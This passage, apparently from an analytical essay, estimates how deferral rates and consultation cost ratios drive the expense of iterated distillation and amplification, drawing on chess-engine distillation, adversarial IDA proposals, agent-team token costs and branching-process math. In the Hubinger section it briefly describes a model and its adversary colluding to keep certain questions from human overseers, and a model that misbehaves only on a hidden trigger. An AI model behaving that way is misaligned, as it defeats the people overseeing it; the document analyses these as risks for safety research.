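In chess the loss is smaller but still large. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament between several engines, with and without search. They also trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search, would evaluate each possible move. They trained it on 15 billion of Stockfish's evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce.

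| Fast system | Rating without search | Rating of the searching system | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaZero's policy network | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| AlphaZero's value network | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's policy network | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
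| Transformer trained on Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 | 95.4% | 99.8% |

A policy network chooses a move in one call, which makes it the closest match to a distilled policy. A value network only scores positions, so it has to run once for each legal move, about 30 times per turn. The transformer also has to run once for each legal move. All the fast systems played worse than the searching ones, even with the extra calls.

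The transformer's rating is 412 points below its teacher's. Part of the gap comes from the transformer's input rather than from distillation. It receives only the current board, so it cannot detect repeated positions, which can lead to a draw. Enlarging the network helps slowly, as going from 136 million to 270 million parameters added 40 points. If each further doubling also added 40, closing the gap would take about ten doublings, which would make the transformer about a thousand times larger. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that new architectures or better training may be needed instead of larger networks.

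Better training can close some gaps. *Stop Regressing* (2024) changed how a transformer of the same size learnt from Stockfish's evaluations, and the transformer caught up on chess puzzles with a version of AlphaZero that used 400 steps of search. But matching a system on puzzles is easier than matching it over whole games. In the table above, the transformer solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, yet its rating is 171 points lower. A game involves dozens of decisions, and small losses on many of them add up. The strongest chess engines still search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero had ratings of 3652 and 3444 in April 2026, on a different scale from the table's.

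### Inputs outside the training data

A network's average playing strength does not show which positions it gets wrong. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer to copy Stockfish's preferred move in a single call. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as a board with three white queens. These positions made up less than half a percent of the data. They tested the network on ordinary positions and on several kinds it had never seen.

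On ordinary positions, the network chose Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time and one of its top three 79% of the time. These figures fell to 30% and 40% on boards with extra pieces, and to 31% and 46% on boards where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

This chess network had no way to hand boards back, but its results give a rough idea of how often such a network might. If it deferred exactly when its move would differ from Stockfish's first choice, it would defer on 44% of ordinary boards and about 70% of the unfamiliar ones. If any of Stockfish's top three moves were good enough, those rates would fall to 21% and 54–60%. So even with a perfect deferral rule, the rate depends heavily on how good an answer has to be.

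Rare inputs have little effect on the deferral rate as long as they stay rare. Unfamiliar boards came up in only 0.29% of the network's turns in standard chess, so handing all of them back would add at most 0.29 percentage points to the rate. Unfamiliar inputs would matter much more if people began using the model for something else. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, the network fell from third to fifth place in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish handles the change better because it searches for the best move the same way in both games.

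The network's failures were also hard to detect. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time, but 90% of its moves were legal. A system that deferred only when the fast model produced an invalid answer would have missed nearly all of these failures. Unfamiliarity was not a reliable warning either. Among puzzles with a single good solution, the network solved 55% of the unfamiliar ones and 59% of the ordinary ones. A useful deferral rule therefore has to predict whether the answer is wrong, which is harder than checking whether the input is new.

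### Running the slow process when the fast one is unsure

The simplest published scheme for IDA is Evans and colleagues' research project "IDA, Fast and Slow". The system first answers each input with one call to the network. It then decides whether to also run a slow process, which makes at most *n* calls to the same network. The decision should balance the slow process's greater accuracy against the time or computing it uses, which the problem statement specifies.

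They suggest two ways to make this decision. Developers could run both processes on every training input and train the system to choose between them. Or they could use a calibrated fast model and run the slow process when its confidence is low. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so if it is 90% confident in each of a thousand answers, about 900 of them are correct.

The proposal gives no formula, but the balance is easy to write down. Suppose the fast answer is right with probability *p* and the slow answer with probability *q*. If a wrong answer does damage *L* and the slow process costs *C*, the slow process is worth running when

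(q − p) × L > C

*L* and *C* can both be measured in fast calls. If the slow process is right 98% of the time and takes 100 calls (*C* = 100), and avoiding a mistake is worth 1,000 calls (*L* = 1,000), the system should defer whenever its confidence is below 88%. If avoiding a mistake is worth 10,000 calls, the threshold rises to 97%. The deferral rate is the share of inputs for which confidence is below the threshold, so the same model would defer more often in medicine than in casual conversation.

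How well this rule works depends on the model's calibration. An overconfident model answers questions it should hand back, which makes it look cheap, while an underconfident one wastes money by handing back questions it could have answered. Evans and colleagues cite a finding that image-recognition networks are poorly calibrated by default, and that adjusting a single learned parameter corrects much of the problem. But developers can only fit this correction to questions they have already collected, so it may fail on new kinds of input.

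They propose testing the idea on mathematics problems and on imitating computer programs, because researchers can easily vary how much computation these tasks require. They also suggest tasks such as planning, chess and strategic video games, where more thinking gradually improves an answer. The system would have to beat one that spends the same computation on every input, as well as simple rules that spend more on harder inputs. It should also compete with adaptive methods that do not use amplification.

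One of the proposed datasets, a set of school mathematics problems, shows how the deferral rate could double without any change to the model. The best network of the time, with 30 million parameters, answered 76% of the problems correctly when the numbers were in the range it had trained on and 50% when they were not. With a perfect rule for handing back the problems it would get wrong, it would defer 24% of the first group and 50% of the second. The example is imperfect, since today's models are far stronger and this network learnt from correct answers, not from an amplified system.

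The same choice could save money during training, because if the fast model already answers some class of problems perfectly, developers do not need to pay for slow answers to more of them. AlphaZero, by contrast, gives each move in play a fixed proportion of its remaining time, however easy the position, so in the terms used here its deferral rate is 100%. Evans and colleagues described the project in June 2019 but were not working on it then, and they report no deferral rate.

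### Expanding only the doubtful parts

A system can also defer on part of a question. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, a post from 2019, Hubinger adds a second model, the adversary, which predicts how good the first model's answers are. The procedure works as follows:

1. A person receives a question and either answers it or writes two subquestions.
2. The model answers both subquestions, and the adversary scores each answer.
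3. The system keeps the answer with the better score. It expands the other subquestion, which means that it goes through the whole procedure again with that subquestion as the new question.
4. The person uses the two answers to answer the original question, or writes two more subquestions.

A little random noise in the scores makes the system occasionally expand the subquestion whose answer looks better, so it also explores branches the adversary rates as safe.

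Hubinger's main aim is to save human effort in training. If every question had two subquestions, a full tree ten levels deep would end in 1,024 questions. The adversarial procedure expands only one question at each level. It could also help people check the model's reasoning. To find one error among a million steps, a person might have to inspect them all, whereas a perfect adversary could lead her to it in about 20 checks.

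In this procedure, the system hands back one of every two subquestions, so the deferral rate within the tree is 50%. It stays there even if the model becomes very good, because the system always expands the worse of the two answers, even when both are fine. Hubinger deals with this in a later step, where the model takes over from the person once the adversary's confidence passes a threshold.

Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested in reply that one procedure could do all of this. For each subquestion, the system flips a coin weighted by the adversary's score. It expands the subquestion if the coin lands heads and otherwise accepts the model's answer, so it can expand neither subquestion, one or both. If the adversary rates both answers highly, the system will probably expand neither, and training then works like ordinary distillation.

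In Shah's version, the deferral rate is the average probability of heads, so it can fall as the model improves. Developers can also set it directly by changing how the odds depend on the score. If they set it too high, the number of expansions grows with every level of the tree, because each question leads on average to more than one further expansion. Hubinger replied that developers would probably need to adjust the threshold during training, because the model's early predictions are poor.

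Both versions depend on the adversary being honest and about as capable as the model it judges. Hubinger warns that the scheme may stop working if either becomes much stronger than the other. If both models have goals of their own, they could cooperate so that the person almost never sees a particular question. A falling deferral rate could then mean either that the model has improved or that the adversary has stopped reporting the model's mistakes. Hubinger also mentions failures that no adversary could find in advance, such as a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a problem nobody can yet solve.

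In his later overview of safety proposals, Hubinger describes a looser arrangement. The model can take the person's place in the amplified system for a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident. He considers the result effectively the same as using a person throughout. If the fraction is 99%, the person handles 1% of questions, regardless of difficulty. With the confidence rule, the person's share depends on the questions and should fall as the model learns.

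This reduces the cost of human time, but not necessarily the cost of computing. If the model replaces the person and still calls other copies for help, the system makes as many calls as before, plus those that replace the person. It becomes cheaper to run only if the model answers immediately when it is confident. The rate of consulting people can therefore be low while the rate of running the amplified system is high. Neither rate has a measured value in Hubinger's two proposals or in Shah's.

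### Breaking a question up or passing it down

A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* described deferral in IDA as a process in which each version of the AI learns from the one before and, when it lacks confidence, passes the question back to that earlier version. If the earlier version is also unsure, it passes the question back again, until the question reaches the human overseer.

The commenter saw a danger that overly cautious versions would send too much work to the human overseers, and that overconfident versions would cause safety failures. The risk of safety failures grows with the length of the chain. If each version has an independent 1% chance of wrongly keeping a question, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% over ten versions and 63% over a hundred. A question that has been passed far down the chain may also be very unfamiliar to the early versions that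 receive it.

Christiano replied that amplification has a dynamic like this, but that the picture is not quite right. An earlier version is generally no more expensive to run than a later one. The main way to handle a difficult question is to break it into simpler pieces, not to give it to a weaker but more robust model. After enough steps, an unfamiliar question should become a set of subquestions like those the model has trained on.

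On Christiano's account, each call costs about the same whichever version of the model answers it, so the expense of deferral comes from the number of calls and any human work. The similar cost per call also means that the newest model can do most of the work on a question it could not answer alone. For example, a model that cannot judge a long contract in one call might still be able to judge each clause.

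But the pieces have to be easier than the whole. Looking one move ahead from a chessboard with 15 knights usually leads to another board with 15 knights, so a search guided by the same network may keep reaching positions the network judges badly. Another exchange in the thread raised a similar problem with learned shortcuts. Suppose a model has to find a string of zeros and ones that passes some test, and has learnt an easy way to guess the first digit. To search for a string one digit longer, the amplified system fixes the first digit and has the model find the rest. The shortcut only worked for the first digit, so it no longer helps, and each search is as slow as before.

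A participant proposed training the model to estimate how likely each partial string is to lead to a solution, so that the system could search the most promising one first. This would shorten the average search but not the worst-case search, so a developer who budgets for the average could still face some very expensive consultations.

Christiano agreed with the commenter's more basic worry that each round of amplification changes the questions the model has to answer, so developers need a guarantee about inputs they cannot yet sample. He thought getting that guarantee was clearly hard, but significantly easier than solving the whole alignment problem. He was less worried about ordinary wrong guesses, as long as the model treats them as provisional and does nothing irreversible. Such a model could answer many uncertain questions itself and hand back only those where a mistake would be permanent,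 so its deferral rate would be much lower than that of a model that asks whenever it is unsure.

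## What does one consultation of the amplified system cost?

The cost ratio, r, is the price of one consultation of the amplified system divided by the price of one fast answer. No published measurement of r for IDA appears to exist, but current prices and the behaviour of similar systems allow rough estimates.

For each consultation, the overseer has to write subquestions, the model has to answer them, and the overseer has to combine the answers. If the overseer is a person, someone has to pay for her time. If it is a model, it has to process the earlier questions and answers again at each step. The user also has to wait while this happens.

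AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same two prices for its own model. Suppose every question and every answer is 500 tokens long. One fast answer then costs

(500 × $8 + 500 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.024

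List prices include the seller's profit, but this has little effect on the ratio between the slow and fast costs when the same model does both kinds of work, because both costs include that profit.

### A model that consults copies of itself

Suppose a model takes the place of Christiano's overseer, with her several hours and hundreds of queries, and asks copies of itself 100 subquestions, one after another. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the consultation costs:

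- $2.40 for the copies' answers (100 × $0.024)
- $2.02 for the coordinating model to write the subquestions and a final answer (50,500 tokens at $40 per million)
- $1.01 for it to process the original question and each exchange for the first time (100,500 tokens at $10 per million, a price that includes storing the text for reuse)
- $2.00 for it to process the stored text again at later steps (5 million tokens at $0.40 per million)

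One consultation costs $7.43 in total, so r is about 310. Without prompt caching, which discounts stored text, the same consultation would cost about $45.

Re-reading grows with the square of the fan-out, k, because each exchange adds a step and gives every later step more text to process. The coordinating model can avoid most of this re-reading by sending all its subquestions at once, but then no subquestion can build on an earlier answer.

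| Fan-out (k) | r, one at a time, with caching | r, one at a time, without caching | r, all at once |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 24 | 39 | 23 |
| 100 | 310 | 1,900 | 220 |
| 300 | 1,400 | 16,000 | 650 |

Even in the last column, each subquestion costs more than two fast answers, because the coordinating model has to write the subquestion and process the reply. Christiano also expects a careful overseer, who keeps people in control at every step, will probably need a larger tree of questions to perform equally well. He hopes this will add little to the cost of the trained model. If both are true, careful oversight increases r.

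Deleting old text does not always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a case in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools had returned to a coding agent raised the bill by 6.8%. The agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and reread it.

### A team of agents

The closest commercial product to an amplified system is probably a team of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a research question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team used about 15 times as many as a chat. If a chat counts as the fast answer and the average cost per token is the same for both, r is 15 and a consultation costs about $0.36.

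The tokens need not all cost the same. Anthropic tested a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, and it beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, Sonnet 4 costs a fifth as much per token as Opus 4. If the subagents used 80% of the tokens, the team would cost only 5.4 times as much as a chat with Opus 4:

15 × (0.2 + 0.8/5) = 5.4

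In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 500 real software problems to agents based on eight models. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mainly because they repeatedly processed the same accumulated text.

The difference in cost is smaller, because stored text is cheap. A fast answer uses 1,000 tokens in the example above, so the agent would use 1.2 million. If 1,080,000 of these are stored text, 100,000 are new input and 20,000 are output, the agent costs $0.43 + $1.00 + $0.80 = $2.23, or as much as 93 fast answers. If a team costs 15/4 times as much as a single agent, as Anthropic's token counts suggest, the total is $8.37 and r is about 350. This is a rough figure, since Anthropic warns that most coding work is harder to divide than research.

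Estimates for other teams fall between these two. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that groups of five agents reviewing code used 42,000–71,000 tokens per run, of which 29–38% were text that the receiving agents did not act on.

If the fast model is itself an agent that works through many steps, r could be as low as 15/4, or about 4. Such comparisons are fair only when both systems do the same tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams because the single agents had most of the token-intensive tasks.

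Consultations caused by deferral probably cost more than the average consultation. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. A model that defers well will defer on its hardest inputs, so r should be estimated from those inputs rather than from a typical sample.

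The cost is also hard to predict, which is a problem for a rule that runs the slow process only when the expected benefit exceeds its cost. Two runs of the same agent on the same problem could differ in token use by a factor of up to 30, though the most expensive of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use, the predictions were too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most.

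A trial run gives a better estimate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used one 11-cent run to predict what an agent would spend on the same task with other instructions and levels of reasoning effort. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. But 11 cents would buy four or five fast answers at the prices above, so a trial before every decision to defer would be expensive.

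Reasoning effort changes both costs in the ratio r. If the model reasons at length and produces 5,000 tokens of output each time instead of 500, a fast answer costs $0.204. The cost of the earlier consultation with 100 subquestions would rise to about $44, but r would fall from 310 to about 210 because the cost of a fast answer rises by a larger factor.

A larger team does not necessarily give a better answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents that had the same computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, agents working independently did 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse where a single agent was already right more than 45% of the time. On such tasks, deferring to a team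 could cost more and give a worse answer.

A team can at least save time by working in parallel. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running subagents and their tools in parallel, although the lead agent still had to wait for the slowest subagent in each group. OpenAI charges 40% less than its standard price for eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours, and three times the standard price for its fastest service. An urgent consultation can therefore cost five times as much as one that can wait, even if the questions and answers are the same.

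### An expert with AI assistants

Suppose a human expert costs $100 an hour and spends one hour on the question with AI help. Anthropic gives an example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. With a small fee for running the session, it costs $0.71. The consultation then costs $100.71, and

r = $100.71 / $0.024 ≈ 4,200

The expert's time makes up more than 99% of this cost. A consultation closer to the one Christiano imagined, with three hours of work and 300 queries, costs $300 for the expert plus $7.20 for the queries, or $307.20 in total, and r is 12,800. The value of r depends heavily on how much the fast model reasons. If it reasons at length and each fast answer costs $0.204, r for the one-hour consultation is about 490.

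### When the parts are harder than the whole

The estimate for a model that consults copies of itself assumes that each copy can answer its subquestion in one call. In an online discussion with Christiano, Dai gave an example where this assumption might fail. An ordinary machine-learning system can learn to predict some property of a molecule from measurements, without an explanation of why the predictions work. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would break the task into the steps of a physical simulation, and Dai thought those steps would be much harder to learn than the prediction itself. An overseer who did not know quantum mechanics would have to invent it first.

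The example challenges Christiano's condition for amplification that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task. He replied that the system has to find whatever structure allows an ordinary learner to make the prediction, and does not have to do quantum mechanics. He agreed that the model might be unable to learn many of the subtasks in a full simulation, in which case training would get stuck. In some cases the useful structure would be an opaque rule that happens to predict well, and developers would need a separate argument that using it is safe.

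Dai then asked why the overseer should not simply train a separate model on the measurements and consult it when needed. Christiano said the scheme could end up looking like that, but thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. He added that amplification would probably still need to reproduce or check most of the work such a model does implicitly.

His reply seems reasonable about how the system could make the prediction, but it doesn't settle how much compute the checking would take. A separate model could answer in one call. If the overseer has to check the answer by simulation, and the copies cannot do the steps in one call, each step becomes another consultation. With ten subquestions per consultation, r is about 24 when the copies can answer them directly. It rises to about 260 if every subquestion needs ten more of its own, and to 2,600 with another level.

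### Fewer people and cheaper models

Developers can reduce r by letting a model take the overseer's place in most consultations, as Hubinger proposed. If people take part in a share h of consultations, the average cost ratio is

r = (1 − h) × 310 + h × 4,200

With the estimates for 100 subquestions and one hour of an expert's time, r is about 700 if people take part in 10% of consultations and about 350 if they take part in 1%. Removing people altogether would only reduce it to 310. At 1%, using fewer subquestions or re-reading less would therefore save much more than cutting human time further. Cutting human time is a real saving only if the model's judgement is a good enough substitute for the overseer's.

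When models do all the work, cheaper models leave r about the same, because fast answers and consultations fall in price together. When a person does most of the work, r rises, because fast answers get cheaper and her time does not. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. A 500-token answer to a 500-token question therefore costs 4.5 cents with the older model and 1.2 cents with the newer one. An hour of the expert's time costs as much as about 2,200 fast answers from the older model, or about 8,300 from the newer one.

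The expert's hour still costs $100, but that is a larger overhead for a developer whose rivals use only cheap, fast answers. Better assistants could offset this by helping the expert work faster. To keep r at 2,200, she would have to finish in 16 minutes instead of an hour.

| Type of consultation | r at current prices | r if model prices fall tenfold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team of agents, research | 15 | 15 |
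| Model with 100 subquestions | 310 | 310 |
| Team of agents, coding | 350 | 350 |
| Model with 100 subquestions, replaced by an expert in 1% of cases | 350 | 720 |
| Expert, one hour | 4,200 | 42,000 |
| Expert, three hours and 300 queries | 12,800 | 125,000 |

After a tenfold fall in prices, the 1% of consultations that involve an expert would cost more in total than the other 99%. To keep r near 350, developers would have to limit experts to about one consultation in a thousand.

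## How does total cost grow with the deferral rate?

Suppose one fast answer costs 1 and the distilled policy always tries to answer first. On a share d of inputs, it then also consults the slower system, at a cost of r. The average cost per input is

1 + dr

Using only the fast model costs a rival 1, so the overhead is dr. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives the same formula for a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over if the answer looks doubtful. If r is 310, as estimated earlier for a model that puts 100 subquestions to copies of itself, deferring one input in 310 doubles the total cost.

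To stay within a budget, a developer has to keep the deferral rate at or below the budget divided by r. The table gives the highest rate allowed under each of the three budgets taken earlier from the debate over the alignment tax.

| Cost ratio (r) | 1% budget | 10% budget | 100% budget |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

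A cost ratio of 10,000 roughly corresponds to an expert spending two or three hours on a question. At that ratio, a 1% budget allows one deferral in a million inputs. Even with a perfect deferral rule, the chess network that Mészáros and colleagues tested would have had to defer on at least 21% of ordinary boards, a rate above every limit in the table.

The overhead is the deferral rate d times the cost r of a consultation relative to a fast call, so halving the cost of a consultation reduces it as much as halving the number of deferrals. A router, which chooses the model before either has answered, skips the fast call on deferred inputs and lowers the average cost to 1 + d(r − 1). With r at 100 and d at 1%, the average falls from 2 to 1.99.

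### Checks, long inputs and weak signals

The formula leaves out the cost of deciding whether to defer. The system makes this decision for every input, so if each decision costs v, the average cost becomes 1 + v + dr.

Elbakoury and colleagues measured this cost in a cascade of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,319 school mathematics questions. Luna answered each question, then rated its confidence in the answer in a separate call. If the rating was too low, the system called Sol. The cascade was about as accurate as Sol alone (97.95% against 97.88%) and reduced the cost by a factor of 2.19. If the ratings had been free, the factor would have been 2.70, so the ratings made up about 19% of the cascade's cost.

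With a tight budget, checking could matter more to total cost than deferral. A check that costs 1% of a fast answer uses up a 1% budget before the model has deferred anything. Hubinger's adversary, a second model about as capable as the first, could use up a 100% budget if each of its calls cost as much as a fast answer. Staying within the two smaller budgets requires a signal that adds almost no cost. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one such signal, the probabilities the fast model gives to its own output.

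Deferred inputs may also be longer than average, which makes them more expensive for both the fast model and the slower system to process. Suppose the model defers 1% of inputs, r is 100, and each deferred input costs ten times as much as the others in both systems. The simple formula gives an overhead of 100%. But the deferred inputs account for 9.2% of the fast model's costs, and the slower system costs 100 times as much for each of them, so the actual overhead is about 920%. A developer should therefore measure d as a share of the fast model's costs, not of inputs.

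Elbakoury and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a router sends 2% of requests to a model that costs 25 times as much per token. If all requests are equally long, sending everything to the more expensive model would cost 16.9 times as much as using the router. If each request in the 2% uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, it would cost only 1.46 times as much.

The deferral rate depends on how well the system can tell right answers from wrong ones. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a cheap model with 90% accuracy and an expensive one with 99% accuracy, with no way to tell which requests the cheap model will get wrong. To reach 98% accuracy, the system has to send at least 88.9% of requests to the expensive model. If it could identify exactly which cheap answers were wrong, and the expensive model still got 99% of those requests right, it would need to send only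 about 8%. With r = 100, the average cost of a cascade would fall from about 90 to about 9.

The expensive model is likely to be less accurate on the requests deferred to it than it is overall, because those requests are harder. In the mathematics test, Sol answered 97.88% of all questions correctly but only 94.12% of those the cascade passed to it. A developer who uses the expensive model's overall accuracy to decide when to defer will therefore overestimate the benefit of deferring.

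### Adding a middle stage

The overhead falls a great deal if a cheaper consultation can settle most deferred inputs before they reach a person. The earlier estimates of r were 24 for a model that asks itself ten subquestions and 4,200 for an expert who spends an hour. If the fast model defers 5% of inputs straight to the expert, the average cost is 211. If those inputs go to the ten-subquestion system first and it settles nine in ten of them, the average cost is

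1 + (5% × 24) + (0.5% × 4,200) = 23.2

This is still far above any of the three budgets, and the expert accounts for 21 of the 23.2.

A middle stage followed by only the last stage saves money if the share of inputs it settles is larger than its cost divided by the last stage's cost. Here that ratio is 24/4,200, or about 0.6%, so even a middle stage that settles few of its inputs would save money.

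Elbakoury and colleagues warn that the same test can mislead in longer cascades. In their example, three stages cost 1, 2 and 100. The cheapest settles only 10% of requests, which looks too few to justify a stage that costs half as much as the next one. With all three stages, the average cost is 12.8. Removing the cheapest stage raises the average to 22, because the middle stage's checker rejects the requests that the cheapest stage used to settle and sends them to the stage that costs 100. A developer has to compare the total cost with and without a stage, instead of comparing each stage only with the next.

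### Which rival sets the baseline?

Companies that use cascades often compare them with a system that sends every input to the slow model. By that measure, deferral saves money. The saving, as a share of the slow system's cost, is

1 − (1 + dr)/r = 1 − d − 1/r

At r = 20 and d = 20%, the average cost is 5. That is 75% less than the slow system's cost of 20 but five times the fast system's cost of 1, so how competitive IDA looks depends on which system it is compared with.

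When r is high, a cascade can have both a large saving and a large overhead. If the slow system costs 1,000 times as much as a fast answer, a cascade that saves 99% relative to the slow system still costs 10 times as much as the fast model alone, an overhead of 900%. Elbakoury and colleagues note that routing papers have reported savings against inconsistent baselines, which makes the papers' results hard to compare.

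For IDA, the relevant rival is the less careful system that customers would otherwise choose, and that system may also pay for slow reasoning on hard inputs. If the rival defers a share d′ of inputs at a cost ratio of r′, and its fast answers cost the same, the overhead of the careful system is

(1 + dr)/(1 + d′r′) − 1

No published work on IDA appears to account for the rival's own deferrals, but doing so can change the estimated overhead a good deal. Suppose both systems have a cost ratio of 100, and the careful one defers 3% of inputs while the rival defers 2%. Their average costs are then 4 and 3 times that of the fast model alone. The careful system's overhead is 33% relative to the rival, compared with 300% relative to the fast model alone.

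The maximum deferral rate also rises. With a 10% budget, the careful system can cost up to 3.3, so it can defer up to 2.3% of inputs, compared with 0.1% in the table above. If r were 10,000 for both systems and the rival still deferred 2%, the limit would be 2.2%. When the rival also defers, a high cost ratio no longer forces the careful system's deferral rate towards zero, but the careful system can defer only slightly more often than its rival.

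This helps IDA only if careful consultations cost about as much as careless ones. Suppose both systems defer 2% of inputs, but each consultation costs 100 for the rival and 310 for the careful system. The rival's average cost is then 3 and the careful system's is 7.2, an overhead of 140%. Christiano thinks a careful overseer will probably need a larger tree of questions, which suggests that such a gap is likely.

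The correction also applies only to work for which rivals use slow reasoning. Christiano measures efficiency against the cheapest system that can do the same task, and for routine questions that may well be a model that answers in one call. A developer who sells both kinds of work would have to keep deferral within the strict limits on routine questions but could defer much more on difficult research.

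### When the model defers subquestions too

A fixed r implies that the copies inside the amplified system answer their subquestions directly. But they are copies of the model that deferred the original question, so they may defer some subquestions too. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, describes a current system in which every subagent has the same tools as its parent and can start its own subagents when its piece of the work is complex.

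Suppose each consultation sends out k subquestions, and the model defers each one with the same probability d as the original question, independently of the others. Let E be the expected number of fast calls for one question. The model always makes one call. With probability d, it also has to deal with k subquestions, each of which costs E on average. So

E = 1 + dkE

and therefore

E = 1/(1 − dk)

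This holds only if dk is less than 1. Otherwise each question leads on average to at least one more deferred question, and the expected cost has no upper limit.

The derivation does not seem to appear in published work on IDA, but the mathematics is standard. In a branching process, each individual has a random number of children, who have children of their own in the same way. Macci and Pacchiarotti (2017), in *Large deviations for i.i.d. replications of the total progeny*, state that if the average number of children is μ, the average size of a family with one founder is 1/(1 − μ) when μ is below 1 and infinite when μ is 1. Here the individuals are questions and μ is dk.

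*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to the safety of AI agents that create other agents. Here the formula gives the expected number of agents that receive permission to take irreversible actions. If each permitted agent creates m others, and each of these receives permission with probability s, that number is finite only if ms is less than 1. An agent can therefore safely create many helpers as long as few of them receive permission, just as a consultation in IDA can have many subquestions as long as the model defers few of them.

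With ten subquestions per consultation, the effect of recursion is small at first and then very large.

| Deferral rate | Calls if copies always answer subquestions | Calls if copies can defer them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 9.9% | 1.99 | 100 |
| 10% | 2 | no finite average |

At a deferral rate of exactly 10%, every question still gets an answer eventually, but the average number of subquestions per question keeps growing as more questions are asked. Above 10%, some questions never get an answer. At 15%, the formula for a family's chance of dying out implies that about 9% of questions would have a tree of subquestions that grows forever.

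The critical deferral rate is 1/k, where k is the number of subquestions per consultation, so it is 1% for consultations with 100 subquestions and 50% for those with two. Shah's coin-flip scheme has two subquestions per question, so its expected cost is finite if the coin lands heads less than half the time. Hubinger's original procedure always expands one of its two subquestions, which puts it exactly at the threshold. It never stops by itself, and its cost grows steadily with depth.

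Recursion, in which subquestions can themselves be deferred, makes little difference to developers with small overhead budgets. If d is the deferral rate and k is the number of subquestions per deferral, the overhead is dk/(1 − dk). With ten subquestions, a 10% budget allows a deferral rate of 0.91%, compared with 1% without recursion. A 100% budget allows 5%, compared with 10%. The risk of a sharp rise in cost is greatest for a developer who accepts a large overhead and then meets harder inputs than expected. If new uses push the deferral rate from 5% to 9%, the average cost rises from 2 to 10 times the cost of answering directly. Without recursion, it would rise from 1.5 to 1.9 times.

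These figures count only the model's answers. If the overseer's own work costs w for each consultation, the average becomes

(1 + dw)/(1 − dk)

In the earlier estimate for ten subquestions, the answers made up 10 of the 24 units of cost and the overseer's work made up the other 14. With w = 14, the average cost is 3.4 at a deferral rate of 5% and about 23 at 9%. The threshold stays at 10% because the overseer's work raises the cost of each consultation but does not lead to more consultations.

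Recursive agents sometimes use fewer tokens than single agents. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) compared the two on tasks that both could solve. On the TextCraft-Synth benchmark, single agents used 1,029,000 tokens and recursive agents used 196,000, because the single agents kept re-reading a long record of their own work. At the prices used in the previous section, the recursive agents would still cost about 30% more, because nearly all of the single agents' tokens were stored text and the recursive agents wrote twice as much output. The recursive agents used more tokens on the benchmark's easy tasks, and on two other benchmarks where the single agents had learnt only short, simple strategies.

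### A few very expensive questions

The average is a poor guide to what any one question will cost. In the recursive model with ten subquestions, the variance of the number of calls is

k²d(1 − d)/(1 − dk)³

Macci and Pacchiarotti also give a formula for the exact probability of each family size, from which one can work out how the calls are distributed.

| Deferral rate | Average calls | Standard deviation | Questions that take one call | Questions that take over 100 calls |
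|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 2 | 6 | 95% | 0.06% |
| 9% | 10 | 90 | 91% | 1.7% |

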